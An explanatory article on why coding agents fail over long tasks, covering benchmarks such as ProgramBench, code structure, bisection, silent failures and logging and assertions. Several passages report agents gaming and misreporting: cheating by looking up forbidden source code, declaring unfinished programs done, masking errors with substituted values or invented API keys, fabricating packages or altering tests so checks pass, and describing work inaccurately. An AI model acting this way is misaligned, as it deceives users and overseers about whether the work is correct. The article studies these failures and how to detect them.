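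The best agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, passed 16.7% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed 50.7% of the steps on average, and 38% of its runs ended with less than 30% done. Feng and colleagues conclude that critical failures often happen early.

The compounding formula offers a simpler explanation. If every step carries the same risk and the first failure ends the run, many runs will end early simply because fewer survive to the later steps. Opus 4.6 completed all the required steps in 20% of runs. A constant risk that gives the same 20% would produce the figures in the right-hand column:

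| Share of steps completed | Runs by Opus 4.6 | Same risk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 30% to under 60% | 20.0% | 23.6% |
| 60% to under 80% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 80% to under 100% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The match is close, so these scores are no evidence that the early steps were harder for Opus. But the comparison rests on only 60 runs, and the score counts completed steps without recording where the first failure occurred. DeepSeek-V3.1 does seem to have had particular trouble at the start. It ended 65% of its runs below the 30% mark, compared with about 47% if the risk were constant.

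On this benchmark, test feedback helped more than extra attempts. Opus 4.6 solved 25% of the tasks at least once in three separate attempts. When it instead received the test results after each round and continued working, it had solved 55% by the third round. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 20% and 40%. With only 20 tasks, these percentages are imprecise.

Repairs can also break behaviour that already worked, which is called a regression. The formula doesn't account for this. Across the benchmark, agents kept more than 98% of the tests for existing behaviour passing, but in 12 to 30% of runs they broke at least one. Opus 4.6 passed all of these tests in 95% of tasks after its second round of corrections and in 90% after its third, though the difference is a single task.

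A plan written by a person helped about as much as the test results. With the plan, which contained no detailed code, Opus 4.6 passed 58% of the time and took 15 minutes on average, compared with 44 minutes for three rounds of correction. Many of the failures therefore probably began with a few poor decisions about how to approach the task, rather than with many unrelated slips. When Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they found few simple coding errors. More often, the agent repeated a fix that had already failed, mistook a problem in the computer's setup for a problem in the code, or lost track of constraints it had encountered earlier in the session.

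### Task length in human hours

The FeatureBench and LongCLI-Bench results both date from February 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR's time horizons cover more recent models. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

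where $t$ is the human time, $H$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $H$, the result is one half.

The compounding formula gives a differently shaped curve. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, would be about a third of the 50% horizon. We can't tell from METR's data whether this is true. METR (2026) estimated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, those changes could alter the ratio between the two horizons by a factor of three.

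Success doesn't always fall smoothly with length either. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon in March 2025 was 59 minutes, succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours and on none that took two to four. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time a task takes people is evidently a poor measure of how many decisions a model might get wrong.

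METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour math problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could solve them separately. Similarly, a large program can be a short task if its parts are easy to write and check independently, but it is a long task if each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the previous fixes can understand.

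Faisal reported that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the compounding formula held, each doubling would mean that models had halved the rate of mistakes they fail to correct. They might be making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizons because METR's agents can run their code. The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if those times were all too long or all too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

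Models have progressed more slowly on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work. The extrapolation adds uncertainty, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. One likely reason is that developers can train models most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Without automatic checks, an agent would also have fewer ways to catch its own mistakes while it works.

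## What does a whole program written by a model look like?

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, has evidence on how often model-written programs work when tested and on how their code is arranged, which matters to anyone who has to repair it. The models designed each program from scratch, and the researchers could compare the result with the source code people had written for the same job.

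### Rebuilding a program from the outside

The 200 tasks come from open-source projects, nearly all in Rust, Go, C or C++. The projects range from 212 to about 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. The projects include a terminal animation of the falling text from *The Matrix*, the database SQLite, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

Besides the documentation, an agent gets the program's executable, the finished file that a computer runs. It can run the executable on any input and look at the result, but it can't read the file's contents. It can write its own version in any language. The hidden tests run that version and check what it prints, which files it writes and whether it reports an error. One test for the database DuckDB creates a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, selects everyone above 150, and checks that the output contains Bob but not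 Alice. A program can pass such tests even if its code is messy.

The agents had no internet access. Yang and colleagues allowed it in a separate trial and used nine models to judge whether the agents cheated. A majority of the judges flagged cheating by the three stronger models on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, which the instructions forbade.

Nine models took the benchmark in May, all in the same minimal harness. None of them passed every test on any task.

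| Model | Tests passed, all tasks | Tests passed, hard tasks | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 24.7% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 28.6% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT 5.4 | 38.3% | 18.0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 17.8% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
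| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4% | 17.9% | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 15.6% | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 16.9% | 7.8% | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT 5 mini | 15.9% | 11.0% | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

The researchers rated the difficulty of each task from the size of the original project and the number of outside libraries it needs when it runs, called dependencies:

$$\text{difficulty} = \log_{10}(\text{lines of code}) + \log_{10}(1 + \text{dependencies}) - 2$$

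A project with 8,000 lines and three dependencies scores about $3.9 + 0.6 - 2 = 2.5$, so it is a medium task. Hard tasks score 4 or more. Every model passed fewer tests on medium tasks than on easy ones, and fewer still on hard ones. Opus 4.6, for example, passed 74% on easy tasks, 53% on medium ones and 25% on hard ones. As in FeatureBench, length may not be the only cause of the drop.

In 98% of runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching the six-hour or 1,000-step limit, so lack of time doesn't explain the low scores. The median run passed only 32% of the tests, so agents regularly submitted programs as finished when most of the tested behaviour was wrong or missing.

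### Few files and few functions

Yang and colleagues examined only solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that they were comparing programs that did roughly the same job as the originals. That left 207 runs on 88 tasks. The median solution had 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 in the original, and 3 files instead of 15. In two thirds of the runs, the folders were less deeply nested than in the original, and many solutions had all their code in one folder.

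These figures mostly describe small programs, because the models did better on those. The median original program in this comparison is about a third as long as the median for the whole benchmark, so we can't infer from these figures what a model's version of a large program such as FFmpeg looks like.

For four of the models, the researchers also counted functions and measured how much of the final code came from the largest single edit. The figures in brackets are for the original programs and differ from row to row because each model did well on a different set of tasks.

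| Model | Functions | Average function length | Code from the largest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 (133) | 29 lines (25) | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 (182) | 35 lines (24) | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (63) | 42 lines (26) | 53% |
| GPT 5.4 | 9 (88) | 26 lines (24) | 96% or 100% |

The models wrote 10 to 29% as many functions as people had, and their functions were longer. Yang and colleagues give both figures for GPT 5.4's largest edit. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 never changed a file after creating it.

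In the table, building a program more gradually did not always give it better structure. Sonnet 4.6 built its programs most gradually, but its functions were 46% longer than those in the originals, while GPT 5.4's were only 8% longer. An agent can add to a program for hundreds of turns without dividing it into smaller parts.

The choice of programming language explains some of the difference in length. GPT 5.4 wrote 79% of its programs in Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C for the same job. Relative to the originals, solutions were shortest when the original was in C or C++, at about a fifth of the length, and longest when it was in Rust, at about half. In the trial that forced a change of language, the share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51%. But Opus 4.7 used Python in only 14% of its runs and mostly chose Rust or Go, yet it still wrote far fewer functions than people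 had.

### Why a large function is hard to repair

The following Python function, an invented example, prints the average of one column in a table. It has the structure that Yang and colleagues found, with several jobs in one function.

```python
def run(path, column, as_json):
    lines = open(path).read().splitlines()
    position = lines[0].split(",").index(column)
    total, count = 0, 0
    for line in lines[1:]:
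        cell = line.split(",")[position]
        if cell != "":
            total += float(cell)
            count += 1
    if as_json:
        print('{"mean": %s}' % (total / count))
    else:
        print("mean:", total / count)
```

The function splits each row into cells at every comma. Suppose the columns are name, age and height, and one row is `"Smith, Anna",34,170`. The comma inside the name produces an extra cell, so every later cell moves one place to the right. When the function calculates the average height, it uses Anna's age, 34, as her height, again without raising an error.

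A programmer who notices the strange average has to consider the whole function, because reading the file, calculating and printing all happen there. It would be easier to search if the program had a separate function for each job:

```python
def run(path, column, as_json):
    values = read_column(path, column)
    show("mean", mean(values), as_json)
```

Now a test can call `read_column` directly and check that Anna's height comes back as 170. If the test fails, the programmer knows which few lines to read. The division also makes the program easier to change. A real tool might have ten commands that read tables. If they all call `read_column`, a programmer can correct the faulty line once, instead of having to find ten copies of it and leaving wrong answers wherever they miss one.

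Shorter code isn't always worse, though. A thousand lines take less time to read than three thousand, and a program of a few hundred lines may be easier to follow in one file than across fifteen. Older projects also accumulate code that a new version doesn't need, such as support for systems that few people still use. But a solution that passes at least 75% of the tests can still fail up to a quarter of them, so some of the code is probably shorter because it lacks features. Across all the runs, higher-scoring solutions tended to contain more code, and nearly all of those above 75% had at least about 200 lines.

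Yang and colleagues measured the structure of the code but didn't ask programmers to read or repair it. We can only infer from that structure that a model's version is harder to work with, and we don't know how much longer people would need.

### Did working in more steps help?

Sonnet 4.6 worked in many small edits and was among the three best models, while the GPT models made few calls and scored lower. But Opus 4.7 passed slightly more tests than Sonnet with about a fifth of the calls and a seventh of the cost, and GPT 5.4 did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with about a sixth of the calls. These comparisons don't show that building a program gradually makes it better.

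Across all runs, the number of calls correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). Yang and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to differences between models, since stronger models tended to make more calls. Sonnet beat Opus 4.7 on the hard tasks, 28.6% to 25.0%. Working gradually may help more on large programs, but with only 29 hard tasks and one run of each, the difference could also be chance.

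A fairer test keeps the model the same and changes how it works. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) did this on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks. They told a single agent to try all the original program's commands and options before writing any code, record the exact results, and check each one before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average score by 6.7 points, from 56%, and increased the cost by 50%. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, the score rose from 47% to 75%.

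The same instruction made little difference for the next model, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.5 points lower with it. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for more than an hour per task without being told to, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. With the instruction, it directly compared its program with the original less often, a median of 10 times instead of 19.

The checks the agent ran before stopping probably mattered more than the number of steps it took. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had no extra instruction, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, another database tool, those checks never connected to a database, so the agent had no evidence that the program could do its main job.

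Extra time had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped work on atlas after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing, and reached 91.1% when it had to continue for four hours. On delta, a program that shows the differences between two versions of a file, the model's score stayed at 74.8% for almost five hours of an eight-hour run.

### How far have the scores risen?

A week after ProgramBench's release, GPT 5.5 became the first model to solve a task completely, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that it did so at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

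Average scores have risen a great deal since May, when the best was 52%. In November, Lyu and colleagues reported that a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 79.5% of the tests on 30 randomly drawn tasks, and a single Opus 5.5 agent passed 90.7% on ten. The mix of tasks doesn't explain the rise. The 30 tasks were divided equally between easy, medium and hard, and giving the three levels equal weight in May's results would put Opus 4.6 at about 51%. The harness may explain part of it, because the newer agents used Codex and Claude Code, while the May agents had little more than a command line.

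Scores on the whole benchmark have also risen quickly. On the measure that requires passing 95% of the tests, the best score in May was 3%, and copies of the official leaderboard on other websites put Opus 5.5 at 70.5% in October. The company Vals AI runs its own version of the benchmark and reports much lower scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model 7%, and copies of the November results show Fable 5.2 at 19%. Vals AI probably counts a task as solved by a stricter standard, so its scores shouldn't be compared directly with the 70.5%.

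Another problem with scores for the Fable models is that Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench tasks with Fable 5, so the score under Fable 5's name was not really its own. The same may be true, at least in part, of the later versions.

### Has the structure improved too?

Lyu and colleagues also compared code written by an older and a newer model. They chose three hard tasks: a program that shrinks style sheets for websites, a compiler for Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), and delta. Each agent had to keep working after it treated the task as finished, in some runs for most of a day.

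One of their measures is cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of places where a function can branch. The `run` function above has a complexity of 4 because it contains one loop and two `if` statements. A higher number means more combinations of conditions for a reader to follow and a tester to cover. The table gives the medians for the three tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Original |
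|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4,193 | 8,341 | 27,030 |
| Files | 1 | 21 | 99 |
| Functions | 113 | 331 | 1,671 |
| Average function length | 33 lines | 30 lines | 18 lines |
| Average complexity per function | 25.6 | 17.6 | 4.5 |
| Tests passed | 75.2% | 92.2% | 100% |

The newer model divided its code into many more files, but its functions were still nearly four times as complex as the ones people had written. The scores improved more than the code's structure did. The change in the number of files is also less certain than it looks, because there were only three tasks, and on delta even GPT-6.1 Sol put nearly all its code in one file. The long runs may have affected the structure too, so the 21 files can't be compared directly with the median of three that Yang and colleagues found in May.

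Lyu and colleagues found one case that suggests better structure leads to better scores. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote 7,728 lines in one file, while a team of agents wrote 22 files and scored 16 points higher. The team's run cost $1,201 and the single agent's $260, but the team was still ahead at equal cost. The researchers had told the team to divide the work into modules, which are separate parts with their own jobs. When they gave a single agent the same instruction, it made up at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. On the style-sheet task, the single agent also used one file and did about as well as the team.

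Dividing a program creates new places for mistakes, because the parts have to fit together. Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to another agent. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those depended on a record of which functions were currently running. Two of the libraries needed that record from the core, but no agent had written the connection. This is an example of the composition gap, since each module looked complete on its own.

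A modular program can still have code that every input passes through, and a mistake there affects every feature. On the Solidity task, the main agent in one team added an error check that wrongly rejected any text in quotation marks followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so valid programs stopped working. The agent then ran 27 checks, all with one-line programs, and none revealed the fault.

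More files can also take more work to combine. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) ran teams of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Adding agents to write code stopped helping beyond four, which Samway and colleagues attribute to the growing number of files that the lead agent had to fit together. Adding agents to plan and explore the original program continued to help.

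Structure can also change without any clear effect on test results. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to rebuild 29 Python libraries. In one condition it had only a description of what the library was for. In another it also had requirements and a design document, which a language model had reconstructed from the original code. With the extra documents, the division into modules was more like the original, scoring 0.63 instead of 0.54 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The pass rates on hidden tests, 33.7% and 35.8%, were not significantly different. A project that judges its agents only by tests could therefore miss structure getting better or worse.

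Some benchmarks now test whether maintainers would accept a model's code. Cognition, which sells coding agents, describes one in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution gets no points if it has a fault that would make a project's maintainer reject it. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Those models are now several months old, and the tasks don't involve building whole programs, but the low scores suggest that code that passes tests may need substantial revision before a maintainer would accept it.

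## Why are the mistakes hard to find, and how do logs and assertions help?

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but someone still has to find the lines that cause the failure, a task called fault localisation. The repair is often short. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 defects from open-source projects, each introduced by one change and fixed by a later one. A language model rated 125 of the repairs as less than 15 minutes' work, yet the median defect stayed in the code for 88 days. One change to Pytest, a tool that runs Python tests, passed review and caused trouble only 23 days later, when Pytest began to collect tests from installed packages on computers that used conda, a package manager.

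Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average, the models completed 61% of the tasks, but they completed only 15% without the defect that the human developers had introduced. When the researchers described the defect to them, the models usually wrote correct code, with an average success rate of 91%.

### Searching the code

A wrong result can come from any line that ran before it appeared, or from a line that the author forgot to write. A programmer narrows the search by checking a value partway through the program. If the value is already wrong, the fault is earlier, and if it is right, the fault is probably later.

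Suppose a model has written 1,200 untested lines, about the typical length of the better solutions in ProgramBench. If each check ruled out half the remaining lines, finding one faulty line would take up to 11 checks. Finding one in a 40-line change to a program that had just passed all its tests would take up to six.

The real difference is larger, because searching for a mistake by halving the code works only if the programmer can tell whether a value in the middle of the program is right. After the 40-line change, the programmer can run the previous version and compare its values, but the 1,200 lines written in one go have no previous version. The only detailed description of what they should compute at each point is the code itself, which contains the mistake.

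People who write a program by hand usually remember what they meant each part to do, but for much new code, nobody has that memory. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that entered the project. The agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically discovered errors only when they inspected the output.

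A wrong result can also appear long after its cause. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Half the runs contained the decisive mistake by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. By then most agents could no longer recover, since the median run became unrecoverable around step 12. The annotators identified the decisive mistake with hindsight, so these figures depend partly on their judgement.

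*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) attributes the failures of agents that build on unnoticed mistakes more to poor checking than to lack of ability. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a basis for further work as human-written code, but agents reviewing code could barely tell whether it was correct.

Faults can also hide one another. A crash at line 10 stops the program before it reaches a fault at line 400. Two wrong calculations can also cancel out. If a shop's program forgets to subtract a $5 discount and to add a $5 delivery charge, the total is still right. Correcting only one of these mistakes makes the total wrong, and a programmer who sees a passing test start to fail may undo the correction. Faults are less likely to hide one another when changes are small, because a 40-line change rarely introduces two.

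### Searching the history

A project with saved versions allows another kind of search. Suppose a program worked last month, somebody has saved 64 versions since then, and the newest one fails a test. The programmer runs the test on version 32. If it passes, the trouble began somewhere in versions 33 to 64, and if it fails, somewhere in versions 1 to 32. Either way 32 candidates remain, and the next runs leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. This method is called bisection, and for $n$ versions it needs at most

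$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

test runs, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 64 versions that is six. Git, the most widely used program for saving versions of code, can carry out the whole search automatically.

If a model builds the 1,200-line program in thirty steps of 40 lines and saves a version after each step, the programmer can bisect the versions to find the step where a test began to fail. This takes at most five test runs and doesn't require understanding the program. A program written in one go has only one version, so the programmer can't search it this way.

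Bisection needs versions that run and a test that gives the same result each time it runs on the same version. A programmer who discovers a fault today can write a test for it and run it on old versions. But if most of the old versions crash before they reach the faulty behaviour, the search can't narrow down where the fault began. Saving a program each time its tests pass is therefore much more useful than saving it half-finished every ten minutes.

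Bisection may also find a change that contains no mistake. Suppose version 10 added the `median` function that gives wrong answers for lists of even length, but until version 50 the program only passed it three numbers. Version 50 lets users choose how many numbers to include, and someone chooses four. Bisection then points to version 50, although the fault has been there since version 10. The result is still useful because the new feature shows how to trigger the fault, but undoing version 50 would leave the fault in `median`.

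Patel and colleagues had the opposite problem. They knew the repair and needed to find the change that had made it necessary. Where developers hadn't named that change, the researchers took the lines that the repair deleted or rewrote and found the change that had introduced them. They still used a language model to check that this change had caused the defect. Tracing lines this way doesn't work when a repair only adds lines, because it doesn't delete or rewrite any.

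### When nothing crashes

Both searches begin with a visible failure. In January 2026, Jamie Twiss described in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* a small test of what happens when a model removes the visible failure and leaves its cause. He gave models a program much like this one, which uses the Python library pandas to read a table:

```python
table = pandas.read_csv("data.csv")
table["new_column"] = table["index_value"] + 1
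```

The table had no column called `index_value`, so the program stopped with an error. Twiss sent the models the error message and asked for corrected code without commentary. No correct repair exists, because the problem is in the data. GPT-4 usually pointed to the missing column or added code that would check for it. GPT-5 replaced the column with the row number:

```python
table["new_column"] = table.index + 1
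```

This code runs without an error but fills the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of the values the user wanted. A chart or average based on the column would look normal.

Twiss made only ten attempts per model with one tiny program. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. He asked for code alone, which discouraged the models from explaining the problem. His test gives a clear example of a silent failure, but it can't show how common such failures are or whether newer models are worse.

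Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab found similar behaviour when they built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in November 2025. In a journal app, an agent made up a placeholder access key for an AI service instead of asking the user for a real one. Every request to the service failed, and the app showed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day" in place of a summary. In another case, the agent's code caught an error and recorded it in the browser's developer console, where ordinary users never look, while the screen kept showing "Generating...".

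A program can also give wrong results silently even when it doesn't hide any errors. If a shop gives 10% off orders over $40, the agent might write code that instead takes 10% off each item over $40. An order of two $25 items should cost $45, but this program charges $50. A single $50 item costs $45 under either rule, so a test that uses one expensive item would pass.

Later measurements suggest that silent failures are common. In 129 of the 212 defects that Patel and colleagues studied, the test for the later repair failed because a value was wrong, not because the program raised an error. These defects came from human developers, so silent failure is not unique to models. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data analysis agent, scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a wrong answer that looked normal. Both sets include only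 known defects or failures, so neither figure is the share of all model-written code that fails silently.

Running the model several times and comparing the answers may not expose the mistake. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bug reports, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, but only 44% of the repairs passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its repairs were wrong. The wrong repairs to the same bug resembled one another far more than repairs to different bugs did, which suggests that GPT-5 misread the problem the same way each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a repair in only 70% of runs, yet it solved more of the bugs (50%).

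Mehta also gave each model a bug report for code he had already fixed. Every model changed the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. A programmer who asks a model to fix a suspected bug may therefore get a change whether or not the bug exists.

### Reporting a gap or filling it

The best answer to Twiss's request was that the column is missing. Models vary widely in how often they give such an answer. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the code depended on values stored in separate files, then withheld all those values. The table shows how often each agent reported that it could not continue.

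| Agent | Runs | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 6 | 0 |

Haiku wrote its own version of the missing file in three of its eight runs. This is a small sample, but Haiku's rate was nearly the same, 13.5%, in a separate set of 96 runs. The four Claude models used the same harness, so the differences between them come from the models. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each used a different harness, which may account for part of their results.

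Instructions can change this behaviour, but not reliably. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up programs that needed a package from an unreachable server. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement for the package or changed the tests. Qwen3.5-Plus, running in the SetupX harness, made the tests pass in all 16 runs. After Matter added a prompt rule against inventing replacements, it still made the tests pass in 15 of 24 runs. In one of those, the agent cited the rule and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

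Matter then built a simpler harness and also ran GPT-5.6 Luna in it. Without further instructions, both models cheated in all 16 runs. Giving them a tool for reporting problems made no difference, because neither used it. When Matter named the forbidden behaviour in the prompt, told the agent to stop and explain, and included a reporting tool that ended the run, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. In Repo2Run, an older harness, these measures worked only after Matter also replaced the harness's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests. The experiment covers only two kinds of missing package and two models, but it suggests that an agent told to get the tests passing needs explicit permission to fail.

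The way an error reaches the agent may also affect how the agent responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a very small experiment in which two Qwen3 models had no permission to read the data for a task. When a software layer changed how the error reached them, the models reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without that layer, the smaller model wrote a result file with invented contents in 33% of its runs, and the larger one did so in 50%.

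### Making the missing column visible

Instrumentation is code or tools that record what a program does as it runs. It can't tell an agent what the missing data should have been, but it can make an invented value much easier to find. Suppose Twiss's program has two more lines, and its table does contain the column at first:

```python
table = pandas.read_csv("data.csv")
table = table.dropna(axis=1)
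table["new_column"] = table["index_value"] + 1
print(table["new_column"].mean())
```

The file has four rows, with the values 2, 0 and 4 in `index_value` and an empty cell in the last row. The author wanted the second line to remove incomplete rows, but `axis=1` makes it remove incomplete columns. The empty cell causes the whole `index_value` column to be removed, so the third line fails. A model then gets the third line to run by using row numbers instead, and the program prints 2.5 when it should print 3.

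An end-to-end test runs the whole program and checks only the final output. It would show 2.5 instead of 3, and any of the four lines could be responsible. Here is the same program, including the bad repair, with two log messages and an assertion:

```python
logging.basicConfig(level=logging.INFO, format="%(message)s")

table = pandas.read_csv("data.csv")
logging.info("loaded: %d rows, %s", len(table), list(table.columns))
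table = table.dropna(axis=1)
logging.info("cleaned: %d rows, %s", len(table), list(table.columns))
assert "index_value" in table.columns, "index_value is missing"
table["new_column"] = table.index + 1
print(table["new_column"].mean())
```

The program now stops before it can print a wrong average:

```text
loaded: 4 rows, ['name', 'index_value']
cleaned: 4 rows, ['name']
AssertionError: index_value is missing
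```

The assertion would have added little to the original program, because pandas raises its own error when a column is missing. It became useful once the model had replaced the line that caused that error. Unlike either error, the log messages show that the column was present after loading and gone after cleaning, so the fault must be in the one line between the two messages. The row count is another clue, because cleaning was supposed to remove an incomplete row but all four rows are still there.

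Without the assertion, a trace of the values would also expose the problem. A trace records what each variable contains as the program runs:

| Row | `index_value` in the file | Correct `new_column` | `new_column` after the bad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | empty | row removed | 4 |

The average of 2.5 looks reasonable, but a programmer who sees the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 can easily recognise the row numbers and knows at once which line to check.

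An assertion can only check an assumption that somebody has thought of, and a model can get the program to run by deleting a failed assertion instead of fixing the mistake. An assertion can also be wrong and stop a correct program. Logs help only if someone reads them, as the journal app with its hidden error message shows. A program that logs every value soon produces more text than a person or a model can use.

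A log of what the program did is also better evidence than a model's account of it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which, according to the agent's explanation, it left out trial accounts, but its database query included them. Someone reading the explanation would have no reason to doubt the result, but a log of the query would show that the trial accounts were included.

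### Automatic checks on data

Some checks are general enough to apply to many programs. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files with 8,760 hourly readings each. The files had no column names, so pandas used the first row of data as names. When the program combined the tables, the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have, but no error appeared. A simple rule that required no language model or knowledge of geomagnetism caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows by flagging any step that multiplied the number of rows by more than five.

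Yan and colleagues tested a larger set of such checks in RADAR, a system that examines each operation an agent proposes. It rejects a query that uses an unknown column name, which is the mistake in Twiss's program. It also rejects a search for the country "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", but only after it has seen every value in the column, since a partial list could omit "United States". When an agent tries to combine two five-row rankings without stating which rows belong together, RADAR requires a rule for matching them before the program can produce all 25 combinations.

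Using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DS-STAR gave silently wrong answers in 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks and RADAR in 289. RADAR also inspects the data files more carefully before the analysis begins, so the checks account for only part of the reduction. Yan and colleagues removed RADAR's parts one at a time and found that each contributed.

Among the answers the agents delivered, the share with a wrongly transformed table fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share based on the wrong data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can check whether a column exists or whether a table has grown unexpectedly, but it is much harder for it to check whether the user wanted last year's sales or this year's.

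### Do debuggers help models?

A debugger lets a programmer pause a program at a chosen line, continue one step at a time, and inspect any value without adding log messages in advance. Early attempts to use debuggers with coding models had mixed results. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In 2024, a system called LDB divided a program into small blocks, recorded the variables after each one, and gave the record to a model to help it correct its code. In 2025, debug-gym gave models direct control of Python's debugger. GPT-4o repaired fewer bugs with it, while newer reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired more. In tests of another system, InspectCoder, models repaired 67.9% of programs when software managed the debugger for them and 25.7% when they had to operate it directly.

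Stepping through a program is an inefficient way for a model to learn what the program does. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) points out that each low-level command requires another call to the model and returns only a fragment of the program's state. A person can enter fifty of these commands in a minute, but an agent has to process its context again for each one.

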